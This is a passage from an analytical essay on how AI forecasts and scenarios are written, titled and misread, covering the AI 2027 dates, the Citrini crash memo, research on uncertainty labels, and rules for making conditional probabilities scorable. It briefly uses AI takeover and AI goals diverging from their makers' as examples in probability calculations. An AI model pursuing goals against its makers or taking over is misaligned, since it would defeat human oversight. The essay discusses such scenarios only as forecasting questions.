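In August the dates moved only slightly. Then METR reported on Anthropic, and on 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues said they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The team's estimates of the chance that AGI, as the table defines it, would arrive before 2028 ranged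 from 35% to 65%.

In the original AI 2027 scenario, the leading company has fully automated its AI research by the third quarter of 2027. A year after Marcus said the scenario had been postponed, its writers thought this milestone would probably arrive on or close to schedule.

This makes the verdict of November 2025 premature. Marcus said that AGI would not come in 2027, and he may yet be right, but he was wrong to treat the matter as settled because Kokotajlo had come to expect slower progress. Kokotajlo could change his mind again, and he did. If critics had written that progress in 2025 was behind the story and that 2027 now looked less likely, nothing that happened in 2026 would have proved them wrong.

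It would be just as premature to call the scenario vindicated. The November announcement is another forecast, and its largest source of evidence is METR's report, which has considerable uncertainties. Other methods in the same post gave different dates. When Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from how much staff said AI speeds up their work, the superhuman researcher arrived in mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, but that model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance.

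Other well-informed people disagree with the new date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their progress for months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted Kokotajlo and Alexander at the launch, has also shortened his forecast, but to superintelligence by 2030.

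The evidence now cited in the scenario's favour also doesn't fully match its story. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research by an amount that the scenario reaches only five months later. But in July, Lifland and Kokotajlo still put measurable progress at only about 75% of the scenario's pace, whereas in the story the speedup and measurable progress rise together. If a superhuman researcher does arrive in 2027, the team will have been right about the year but partly wrong about how AI would get there. Its arrival that year also would not show that the AI's goals differ from its makers', the part of the story that readers found frightening.

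If AGI does arrive in 2027, that will be strong evidence for the people who thought it plausible, and much stronger evidence than a forecast of its arrival. The forecaster in the first section's example gave 2027 a 20% chance, and the sceptic gave it 2%. If AGI comes that year, the odds shift in the forecaster's favour by a factor of ten, but if it doesn't, they shift in the sceptic's favour by a factor of only 1.2.

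Report 9 had a similar reversal when the Edinburgh team's rerun suggested that the ridiculed figure of 510,000 deaths was too low. Nobody can check that figure against a real outcome, because the epidemic was not left to spread unchecked. AI 2027 can be checked soon, since 2027 begins in a few weeks. The test will be fair unless someone slows AI development, which Lifland and colleagues are asking companies and governments to do.

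### How much was the team's own fault?

The title was the most damaging choice. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, so the team had time to notice that 2027 was no longer anyone's median. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. That explains why they didn't rewrite the scenario, but they could easily have changed the title.

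The team had considered other titles for AI 2027. Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", whose predictions had held up well. His second choice was "Crunchtime 2027", and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which he used as an unofficial subtitle. He has since said that only the third would have been better than the title they picked, though its proposed web address still included 2027.

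A critic who also fears AI takeover complained that the name "AI 2027" would attract attention now but damage credibility in 2027. One of Kokotajlo's colleagues replied that AI 2027 was obviously not a confident prediction, that the year was plausible and close to the most likely one, and that the website said so. Another commenter thought the name hardly mattered, because nobody would mind it if AI had plainly become transformative by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would have been no better if it hadn't.

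The colleague's defence is accurate about what the website contained, but in April 2025 readers had to open a footnote to learn that the medians were later than 2027. The commenter overlooks the most likely failure, which is that AI arrives a few years late. In that case, a title with a later year, or no year, would have spared the team most of what happened in November 2025.

Lifland told AXRP that the name AI 2027 contributed to a stronger focus on dates than the team had anticipated, and that some people fixed on 2027 exactly. But he thinks many readers drew the lesson the team wanted to convey, that AGI could come soon. He also said that the scenario got more attention than the team's median expectation, perhaps at his 90th percentile. The team had worked hard at getting people to read the scenario and had thought less about how a mass audience would interpret it.

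A graph the team posted to promote the scenario made the problem worse. It showed a curve of AI's growing abilities that reached superhuman coding in March 2027. The blogger titotal noticed that the curve did not match the calculations behind it. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the curve did not closely match their model's typical path to that date, and apologised.

That mistake mattered because the model's early dates depended heavily on the shape of the curve. In one version, the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on, and together they can never take more than 45 months, however many there are. Such a model reaches a horizon of any length, even a trillion years, in under four years, even if today's AI could manage only a nanosecond's work. Lifland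 and Kokotajlo defended faster-than-exponential growth as plausible, but conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. A reader who saw only the graph would have mistaken this assumption for a trend in the data.

By July 2025 Lifland had moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because criticism of the method had led to corrections to the model. This was months before anyone noticed that the forecast dates were moving later, and the criticism got far less attention than Kokotajlo's remark.

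The journalists who attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo are responsible for that error, since the label was next to the graph. Marcus is responsible for presenting a later median as a certainty. But the team is mostly responsible for the belief that it had predicted AGI for 2027, because it put the year in the title and the medians in a footnote.

Lifland and colleagues don't seem to have learned much from the misreading of AI 2027. They titled their November 2026 post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" and put the condition about a deliberate slowdown a few paragraphs later, in brackets.

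## Does the label "a scenario, not a prediction" work?

The AI 2027 team had said they were aiming for accuracy, so they could not call their story "not a prediction". Other authors do use that label. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay by Citrini Research about an economic crash caused by AI, says near the start, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." It came out on Sunday 22 February 2026. American shares fell the next day, and within a week much of the financial press was discussing the essay as a forecast.

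### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research is a small investment research firm. Its founder, James van Geelen, wrote the essay with Alap Shah as a fictional memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. AI agents have become good enough to do much white-collar work. Companies lay people off and spend the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so some companies lose sales and cut more staff. Software firms default on their loans, and well-paid borrowers with spotless records start to miss mortgage payments.

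The memo names real companies and includes invented, dated headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times. According to RCM Alternatives' *When Skynet Writes a Substack*, the memo ends with a reminder that it is still February 2026.

The crash depends on AI continuing to improve at its recent pace, companies adopting it quickly, and the government doing little. But a memo from the future has to report all of this as history, so the conditions read like facts.

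Many writers dropped the label at once. The next day, the headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) said the S&P 500 was "to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". IBTimes UK called the memo a prediction in the title of its article, *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*. Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026), called the memo a "highly speculative piece of financial fiction" but also said that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit". Lichtenberg added that the memo presents software and consulting jobs as "currently collapsing". In the memo, job adverts in those fields collapse in November and December 2026, nine months after Citrini published it, so Lichtenberg had mistaken the memo's fictional past for a claim about the present.

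The rebuttal he was reporting was *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), from the trading firm Citadel Securities. It pointed out that adverts for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work looked stable. These figures show that the crisis had not begun by February 2026, but the memo has it starting later. Flight's list of what a lasting collapse in demand would require is more useful. Adoption would have to speed up sharply, AI would have to replace nearly all labour, governments would have to do nothing, companies would have to reinvest very little of their profits, and computing power would have to grow without limit. These conditions are probably too strict, since unemployment of 10.2% is only about six points above the rate he quotes. But he separated them from the plot, so readers could judge each one.

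Five days after publication, van Geelen answered his critics on Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots. In the transcript, StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), he gives the scenario a probability of "maybe 10, 15 percent" and says his own base case is closer to his critics' views than to the essay. He says he learned that "you can bold it, and people will still not read it", and that he would not have named individual companies if he had known the essay would get 30 million views. Oninvest reports that he also told Bloomberg he wouldn't have made the essay free if he had known shares would react.

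### How much of the fall did the essay cause?

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow Jones index by 821 points, or 1.7%. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), the Associated Press report on the day's trading, cites President Trump's announcement on Saturday that he would raise a new tariff from 10% to 15%, and investors' continued selling of shares in companies that AI might undercut. It does not mention the essay. The tariff news and the essay both appeared while markets were closed, so we can't use the timing of the fall to separate their effects.

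The falls in individual companies' shares are better evidence. CNN, quoted by the blog Observational Epidemiology (2026), reported that American Express fell 7.2%, DoorDash 6.6% and the private equity firm KKR 8.9%. The memo names all three, and a tariff on imports is a poor explanation for a steep fall in a food delivery company. But CNN may have picked these examples because they had fallen so far. Blue Owl, a lender that the memo also names, fell only 3.4%. CrowdStrike fell 9.8%, which Choe links to a new security tool from Anthropic. IBM fell nearly 13%, and *A Substack Post Spooked Wall Street. That Should Worry All of Us* (2026) partly attributes this to Anthropic's announcement that its AI could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language.

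A proper test would compare every company in the memo with similar companies that it leaves out. Without one, my best guess is that the essay probably caused much of the fall in some of the named companies' share prices, but its effect on the whole market could be anything from almost nothing to a large part of the 1% fall. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) rightly suggested only that a piece of fiction may have helped cause the dip, which would be a first.

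Even if the essay caused the fall, investors may have understood the label. Suppose an investor thinks the scenario would cut the value of the S&P 500 by 38% if it happened. Raising their estimate of its probability by 2.6 percentage points, say from 5% to 7.6%, would justify a price about 1% lower (0.026 × 38%). American Express's 7.2% fall is harder to explain this way. If the scenario would halve the company's value, investors would have had to raise their estimate of the scenario's probability by more than 14 percentage points in one weekend.

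In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman sees a precedent in Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He recalls that thousands of Americans panicked even though the programme occasionally reminded listeners that it was a drama, but media historians doubt that the panic was nearly that large. The comparison fits the headline writers better than the investors, because listeners who fled believed that Martians had landed, whereas investors who sold shares only had to think a crash was a little more likely than before. Still, as Krugman notes, the essay contained no new facts, so any investors who changed their estimates because of it were responding to a story.

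### Do people discount a story they know is hypothetical?

Extra detail can make an event seem more likely. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The longer story can't be more probable, because it includes the suspension, yet its average estimate was 0.47%, against 0.14% for the suspension alone. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the short one to mean "a suspension without an invasion".

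The forecasters have a partial defence, because those who saw only the short statement may not have thought of Poland, while the long one described a plausible route to a crisis. The two averages contradict each other, but the lower one may have been the mistake. Similarly, a vivid AI scenario may push a reader's estimate too high, or it may correct an estimate that was too low because the reader had never imagined how the outcome could happen.

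Telling people that a story is hypothetical does not seem to remove this effect. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Ross, Lepper and colleagues had participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and then explain an event in a patient's later life. Explaining the event made participants judge it more likely, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

Green and Brock (2000) came closer to testing a label in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, with four experiments of 69 to 274 participants each. In their main story, a psychiatric patient murders a child in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs about the world shifted to match the story. Whether the researchers labelled the story fact or fiction generally made no difference.

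These results suggest that a label does little to stop a story from changing what readers think is likely. They don't show whether a label stops readers from misremembering what the *author* claimed, which was the main problem with Report 9. A reader could correctly recall that Citrini did not predict a crash and still think one more likely than the evidence warrants, while another could dismiss the crash as absurd and remember Citrini as the firm that predicted it.

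None of these experiments used an AI scenario, but researchers could easily run one that did. They could give one group the Citrini memo with its label, a second group the memo without the label, and a third group a version with "we think this has a 10 to 15% chance" beside the unemployment figure. A week later, they would ask everyone what the authors had claimed and how likely they think a crash is.

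### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some authors leave out probabilities and ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) tested this during the pandemic with five survey experiments on more than 6,000 American adults. Emphasising the uncertainty of COVID projections reduced trust in science in some contexts. Downplaying it could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but a later reversal in the projections could weaken that gain or reduce trust.

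A confident number may therefore increase support at first but reduce it later. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested both stages on 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Participants read about a hypothetical COVID vaccine. Some saw a single figure for how safe or effective it was, and others saw the same figure with a range around it. The range did not reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. Participants then saw updated results, which were worse than the original figure but just inside the range. Those who had seen the range still lost some confidence in the vaccine, but less than those who had seen only the single figure.

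How authors express uncertainty also matters. In the earlier research that Stedtnitz and colleagues review, readers reacted worst to uncertainty from disagreement among experts, and vague words reduced trust more than a numerical range did. In one experiment, adding ranges to projections of COVID deaths changed neither trust in the figures nor support for public health measures.

This is encouraging for authors of AI scenarios, with two reservations. A range protects an author only if the outcome falls inside it, and Omicron deaths fell outside SAGE's range. And Stedtnitz and colleagues tested ranges but not conditions. Readers of "between 230,000 and 790,000 deaths" can see that the number is uncertain, but not that it applies only if nobody acts.

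Researchers often claim that failed scenarios destroy trust, but not all of them have measured trust. Niv-Yagoda, Barnea and Rubinshtein Zilberman (2022), in *The role of models as a decision-making support tool*, compared Israel's official COVID scenarios with what happened. Two teams had projected 8,600 to 21,600 deaths and a third had projected 46,772, but the first wave killed 289 people. They write that public trust and cooperation began to weaken as the gap became clear. That may be true, but they did not measure trust, and Israelis had other reasons to tire of the rules, including three lockdowns in under a year.

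Research on weather warnings offers stronger evidence about false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. A false alarm rate one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The areas may have differed in ways the analysis missed, but the pattern held across several measures of the rate.

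In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn tested the same idea in a laboratory game. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. Adding the probability of ice to the forecast led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

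People in tornado-prone areas hear many warnings, but few readers have yet seen the date of an AI scenario pass, so it is hard to estimate how much harm the first few misses will do. The road-salting result suggests that authors would do better to attach a probability to each warning than to issue fewer warnings. A reader who remembers a probability of "10 to 15%" has no reason to count the warning as a false alarm if 2028 passes uneventfully.

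### Informing readers and protecting authors

The label should tell readers what the author is claiming and protect the author from blame for claims he never made. Judging by the headlines, Citrini's label did a poor job of informing readers, but it still protects against unfair blame fairly well. If American unemployment is 5% in June 2028, anyone who calls the memo a failed prediction will be wrong, even if many people remember it as one.

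The label doesn't protect an author who also claims accuracy, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did for AI 2027. It also fails when an author uses a scenario to urge action. Suppose a precaution costs 10 billion dollars and would prevent a loss of 1 trillion. It is worth buying only if the loss would otherwise have at least a 1% chance of happening. Anyone who recommends it is therefore claiming that the probability is at least 1%, and that claim can be wrong. If someone questions it, the author can't reply that the scenario was never a prediction. Calling a number "only a worst case" has the same weakness.

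Van Geelen wants governments to prepare for mass job losses, so he has to defend some probability. He gave one, 10 to 15%, on a podcast, but far fewer people will have heard it there than read the essay. On the day he recorded the episode, the prediction market Kalshi priced a "Citrini scenario" contract at 11.6%, within his range. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, the contract pays out if at least three of five economic conditions are met before July 2028.

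Yudkowsky and Soares also urge drastic action, but they base their case on their arguments, not on the Sable story. Their disclaimer therefore protects only the story, and they don't claim that it protects the arguments.

### Why write a story at all?

Even if stories distort judgement and labels don't correct it, stories have one advantage over a table of assumptions: they make an author explain how one number leads to the next. To get from layoffs to a mortgage crisis, Citrini had to describe who loses their job, which loans fail, who holds them and why those holders can't wait. Critics can challenge each of these steps.

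Critics attacked the memo, and van Geelen conceded some of their points. In the memo, AI-written rivals destroy DoorDash's business within months. On the podcast, he accepted that a delivery company's strength lies more in its drivers and customers than in its code. He also conceded that large companies change their software more slowly than the memo describes, so its timeline was "probably aggressive". Critics would have found it much harder to correct a bare claim that unemployment might reach 10%.

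The story also reached people who would not have opened a technical report, and some of them made good use of it. After the memo appeared, the asset manager Aberdeen Investments added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs" to its set of economic scenarios. It was inspired by Citrini but uses what the firm considers more coherent economics. Probably the best outcome for a vivid scenario is that someone with a model takes the idea, repairs the logic and drops the invented headlines.

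But the attention a scenario attracts can also hurt people other than its author. People who sold American Express shares on Monday because of a story that its author thought 85 to 90% likely not to happen may have lost money. Van Geelen could have added one sentence at the top giving that number.

### Which choices have evidence behind them?

The evidence is strongest for giving numerical ranges, which Stedtnitz and colleagues found did little harm and helped when bad news came. LeClerc and Joslyn's game supports stating a probability, but its players, unlike readers of an AI scenario, could check each forecast the next morning.

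Good laboratory evidence also supports describing a second outcome. In three experiments reported in *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Hirt and Markman asked some participants to explain one hypothetical outcome of an event and others to explain two. Explaining one outcome biased participants towards it, and explaining a second reduced that bias if the second seemed plausible. This favours sets of scenarios, like those of the Centre for Future Generations, over a single story. It gives less support to AI 2027's two endings, because both follow the same rapid progress through 2027 and so offer no alternative to that timeline. Participants also wrote the explanations themselves, and reading a second story may reduce the bias less.

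The case for choosing a title and headline number carefully rests on examples. The AI 2027 title clearly shaped what people remembered, but nobody knows how many of them would have remembered the scenario under a duller title. Citrini put 10.2% in the first line of its memo and 38% in the second, and journalists repeated both, as they had repeated Report 9's 510,000. Leading with a less extreme figure might have led to less extreme headlines, or to less coverage.

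None of these experiments tested the most obvious remedy for what happened to Report 9, which is to put the condition right beside the number. This would probably help people who read the original. It may do little for everyone else, because a journalist who shortens the sentence into a headline can cut the condition too. An author can make that harder by building the condition into the number's name, for example by calling 510,000 "the no-response toll" wherever it appears. This is easy to try, but for now it is only a plausible idea.

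## How can conditions and probabilities be stated so that outcomes can be scored?

Putting a condition right beside a number is useful only if someone can later tell whether the condition held. The condition in "Without regulation, AI will automate AI research by 2027" is easy to see, but the sentence is too vague to score. Several governments already regulate AI in some way, so the condition, read literally, has already failed. "Automate" could mean that AI does most of the work or all of it, and "by 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. "Will" expresses a certainty that the author may not feel.

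### Rewriting one sentence

The author first has to decide which kind of regulation matters. The Centre for Future Generations needed a similar definition for its scenarios and chose a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, that restricts AI development above some threshold. Anyone could check whether such an agreement exists, but the definition excludes a treaty between the US and China alone, which would slow most of the leading companies. A better condition for this sentence is that no American law or treaty caps the computing power used to train AI models or requires official permission to train them.

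The condition needs its own deadline, because a law that takes effect on 30 December 2027 can't delay anything in 2027. Suppose the author picks 1 July. If AI automated research in March and Congress responded with a law in May, a grader would wrongly file the case under "regulated". To prevent this, the author adds that a rule counts only if it was in force before the milestone.

The milestone is harder to define. The Centre's threshold, a threefold speed-up, could be reached while people still choose every experiment. Lifland and colleagues' "superhuman AI researcher" is a stricter test, but it depends on what a company would do if it had to choose between AI and the best human researchers. No company will face that choice, so a grader would have to guess. The author could instead use a milestone that a company can demonstrate: an AI does the company's research for three months without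 human help, at least as fast as its researchers worked before they had AI.

The sentence also needs a *resolution rule*, written in advance, that specifies the deadline, the evidence that will decide the outcome, and who will judge it. Companies may keep their best AI to themselves for months, so the judges need some time after the deadline. They also need a default ruling for when they can't tell what happened.

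Finally, the author replaces "will" with probabilities. The sentence now reads:

> The milestone is reached when a company's AI has done the company's AI research for three months without human help, at least as fast as its researchers worked before they had AI. There is a 70% chance that no American law or treaty capping the computing power used to train AI models, or requiring permission to train them, will be in force by 1 July 2027 and before the milestone is reached. The chance of reaching the milestone by 31 December 2027 is 50% without such a rule and 10% with one. Three judges, named today, will decide by 30 June 2028 from published evidence and anything companies show them. If they can't tell whether something happened, they will rule that it didn't.

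No newspaper would print that, but a short version keeps the condition: "50% by the end of 2027 if nobody restricts training, 10% if somebody does." The numbers are invented, and together they give four possible outcomes:

| | AI automates AI research | It does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction on training | 35% | 35% | 70% |
| Restriction in force | 3% | 27% | 30% |
| Total | 38% | 62% | 100% |

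The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%. So although the author first wrote that AI *will* automate AI research, they think it probably won't happen by that date.

Publishing all three inputs also lets readers see why a forecast changed. If an election raises the probability of no restriction from 70% to 90%, the overall probability rises from 38% to 46%, even though the author has learned nothing new about AI.

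Several dates, each with a probability, show more of what an author believes than a single deadline does. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each gave three dates for the automation of coding. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would happen by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Their medians are about two years apart. But if development continues at full speed and coding is still not automated in May 2030, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome less than a 10% chance and Lifland almost 50%.

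### What would count as a slowdown?

Authors can also seem to change their minds when they switch from the overall probability to a conditional one (from 38% to 50% in the invented example). Something like this may have happened at AI Futures Project. In August 2026 the group admitted that it had not been very clear about whether its dates described what would happen in the world or what would happen at full speed. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns, but in practice they had not thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group decided that its dates would from then on assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Part of the difference between its older and newer dates may therefore come from the change in condition, and it would be hard to work out how much.

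The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has a slightly different condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If investment collapsed, development would no longer be going as fast as is technically feasible, so the August condition would fail. But nobody would have slowed it deliberately, so the November condition would still hold, and a missed date would count against the forecasters.

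Some events would be easy to classify under the November wording, and others would start an argument:

| Event in 2027 | Deliberate? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China agree to slow AI development | Yes | Yes |
| An earthquake halts chip production | No | Yes |
| A company withholds a finished model but keeps developing | Yes | Probably not |
| The leading company pauses for three months and its rivals carry on | Yes | Disputed |
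| Governments block new data centres to protect electricity supplies | Disputed | Depends on how many |

The first row describes what the group itself wants, and nobody would blame the forecasters for missing a date in that case. In the last two rows, a forecaster whose forecast was wrong could find an excuse, and a critic could reject an excuse that was fair.

The group could settle most such disputes with its own model. Since August the model has simulated the leading company's training runs, partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce computing power. The group could announce now that it will count a slowdown as substantial if entering it into the November version of the model delays the median by at least three months. Three months is arbitrary, and the model's recent predictions were badly wrong, but a rough rule chosen in advance is better than a careful one chosen once the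 outcome is known. "Deliberate" could mean that the people who imposed the delay gave the risks of AI as a reason. By that test, blocking data centres to protect electricity supplies would not count.

### When does "we expect" turn out to be false?

Readers can pin down a vague forecast even when its authors haven't. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It described these systems as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis from an AI safety organisation, turned that description into three abilities:

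- AI can do virtually all AI research without human help, about as fast as it would proceed with human labour.
- In most scientific fields, AI can take over virtually all the research that any one company or laboratory could do remotely.
- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there may not be enough computing power to do them all at once.

If AI obviously lacks all three abilities at the start of July 2027, the prediction is false. That deadline gives Anthropic a few months beyond "early 2027". According to the analysis, the first ability is the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies, but outsiders may have to wait if the strongest systems stay inside the companies.

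The rule favors Anthropic, since any one of the three abilities is enough to avoid a clear failure. If AI can run AI research by July 2027 but can't do most office work, the prediction will be neither clearly false nor clearly true. A complete rule would also specify what counts as success.

Redwood Research also had to guess a probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had elsewhere used weaker words such as "could", which might mean only 25%. The analysis settled on about 50% and gave its own estimate of 6%. The guess affects what the outcome will prove:

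| | If Anthropic meant 50% | If Anthropic meant 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives in time | Odds shift to Anthropic by 8.3 | Odds shift to Anthropic by 4.2 |
| It does not | Odds shift to Redwood by 1.9 | Odds shift to Redwood by 1.25 |

If the prediction turned out wrong, that would be modest evidence against Anthropic on the first reading and hardly any on the second. Anthropic could have removed the ambiguity by giving a number.

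Redwood Research also looked for signs that would appear before July 2027, for anyone who needs to act sooner. The ideal sign is one that Anthropic would expect and sceptics would not. Amodei had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of all code, but Redwood considers this a poor measure. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster even when it was probably writing most of their code.

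The analysis instead compressed the events of AI 2027 into 60% of the time to build the timetable that Anthropic's prediction seemed to require. Research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September. This is far more useful than a single date, but it lacks a rule for deciding whether each milestone has been met. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as productive, which would put the company ahead of the timetable. Kokotajlo himself estimated in August that AI made programmers only twice as fast, which would put the company behind. An author who uses "speed-up" as a milestone should name the survey or experiment that will measure it.

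### Ten likely steps

Most AI scenarios make many claims. If a scenario has ten steps that are each 80% likely, as in the example about Sable, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. For an even chance, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

Each step's percentage has to be its chance given that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two steps are each 80% likely on their own, and the second happens whenever the first does. The chance of both is 80%, but multiplying the two numbers gives 64%. A critic who multiplies stand-alone probabilities can therefore make a long scenario look much less likely than it is.

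A story that is wrong as a whole can also be right about most of its steps. If the ten steps succeed or fail independently, at least eight of them will happen about 68% of the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that defenders of detailed scenarios like them because critics have to identify the step they doubt. Sceptics reply that a string of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Both are right, and the author can help both by saying which steps the argument depends on and which are only illustrative.

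One way to tell which steps in a scenario matter is to estimate the chance of the final outcome with and without each step. Suppose an author gives AI takeover a 40% chance if China steals the leading model and 35% if it doesn't. The theft makes little difference to the outcome. If takeover has a 40% chance when AI can automate its own research and 3% when it can't, the conclusion depends heavily on that step, and a reader who doubts the step should doubt the conclusion.

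Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific guess is worth making even if it is improbable. For the AI's goals, he and his coauthors listed several hypotheses in a supplement and put the most likely one into the story. He also thinks they should perhaps have included more extraordinary events, although critics could have attacked each one. A short note beside each such detail ("one of several possibilities, perhaps 15%") would remove much of the basis for that criticism, and readers would not have to find the supplement.

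The November forecast of very capable AI depends on the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. Tadepalli argues that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually doubt this step, because data from outside AI research may be slow to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its findings don't bear on this step.

A separate probability for the step would show where forecasters disagree. Suppose one of the November forecasters gives the first milestone a 75% chance of arriving before 2028 and the second a 45% chance. If the second can't come without the first, the step between them must have a 60% chance (0.45 divided by 0.75). A sceptic might accept the 75% but give the step only 20%, which makes the second milestone 15% likely. Their forecasts for the second milestone would then differ by 30 percentage points even though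 they agreed about METR's evidence.

### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

In the rewritten sentence, the milestone has a 50% chance without a restriction on training and a 10% chance with one. The restriction itself may account for only part of this 40-point difference, because the worlds in which Congress restricts training may also differ in other ways. For example, Congress might act mainly after a frightening incident that also scares off investors and makes companies more cautious. The table divides 100 imagined worlds accordingly and shows in how many of them AI automates AI research.

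| | No restriction | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 33 of 60 (55%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Frightening incident | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| All worlds | 35 of 70 (50%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

The bottom row contains the author's original numbers, but in each of the other rows the restriction lowers the chance of the milestone by only about 15 points. The rest of the gap in the bottom row exists because most of the restricted worlds had an incident and most of the unrestricted worlds didn't. The chance of the milestone would be about 27% if Congress restricted training in all 100 worlds and about 43% if it restricted training in none.

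The gap can also understate what the restriction achieves. If Congress acts because AI is progressing unusually fast, the milestone was already close in the worlds where the restriction passes.

Both kinds of number are legitimate, but they have different uses. Someone who wants to know what to expect after hearing that the restriction has passed should use the 10%, which takes account of whatever led Congress to act. A senator deciding how to vote needs to know the effect of the restriction itself. An author who means that effect should describe an intervention, for example, "If Congress restricted training for reasons unconnected with recent AI news, the chance would fall from 43% to 27%."

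Modellers can do this more easily because they can change one thing and hold everything else fixed. Runge and colleagues recommend pairing simulations across scenarios, so that both runs have the same starting conditions and values for everything uncertain, and differ only in the scenario. An author without a model can do something similar by imagining one future in detail and asking what the restriction would change in it.

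Some conditions are meant as evidence that an outcome is near rather than as causes of it. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the superforecasters' median was 8%, rising to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Such a result would be evidence that acceleration is near, but a company that obtained it by training its AI on the test questions would not bring acceleration any closer.

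Pairs of numbers like these also allow a consistency check. If one forecaster gives both numbers, she can't think the result more than 44% likely, because 44% of 18% is already 8%. If she thinks the result 30% likely, she must put the chance of acceleration without it at about 4%. The survey's figures are medians, so they need not pass this check. Authors can run it on their own conditional probabilities before publishing them.

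### Rules from epidemic modelling

Epidemiologists have had to design scenarios under pressure, and some of their rules also apply to AI scenarios. Runge and colleagues start with the purpose, because comparing policies requires different scenarios from helping people imagine more possibilities. The organisers of the US COVID-19 hub later struggled to work out what each of their rounds had been for. Runge and colleagues also separate *decisions*, which the audience can make, from *uncertainties*, which it can't control. The same factor can be either depending on the audience, so a restriction on training is a decision if the scenarios are for Congress but an uncertainty if they are for an investor.

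They think the most important design crosses a decision with an uncertainty. An AI version might compare restricting training with not restricting it, both in a world where it is easy to give AI its makers' goals and in one where it is hard. If the same choice is better in both worlds, Congress doesn't need to wait to learn which one we are in. If not, research on that question is worth funding before the vote.

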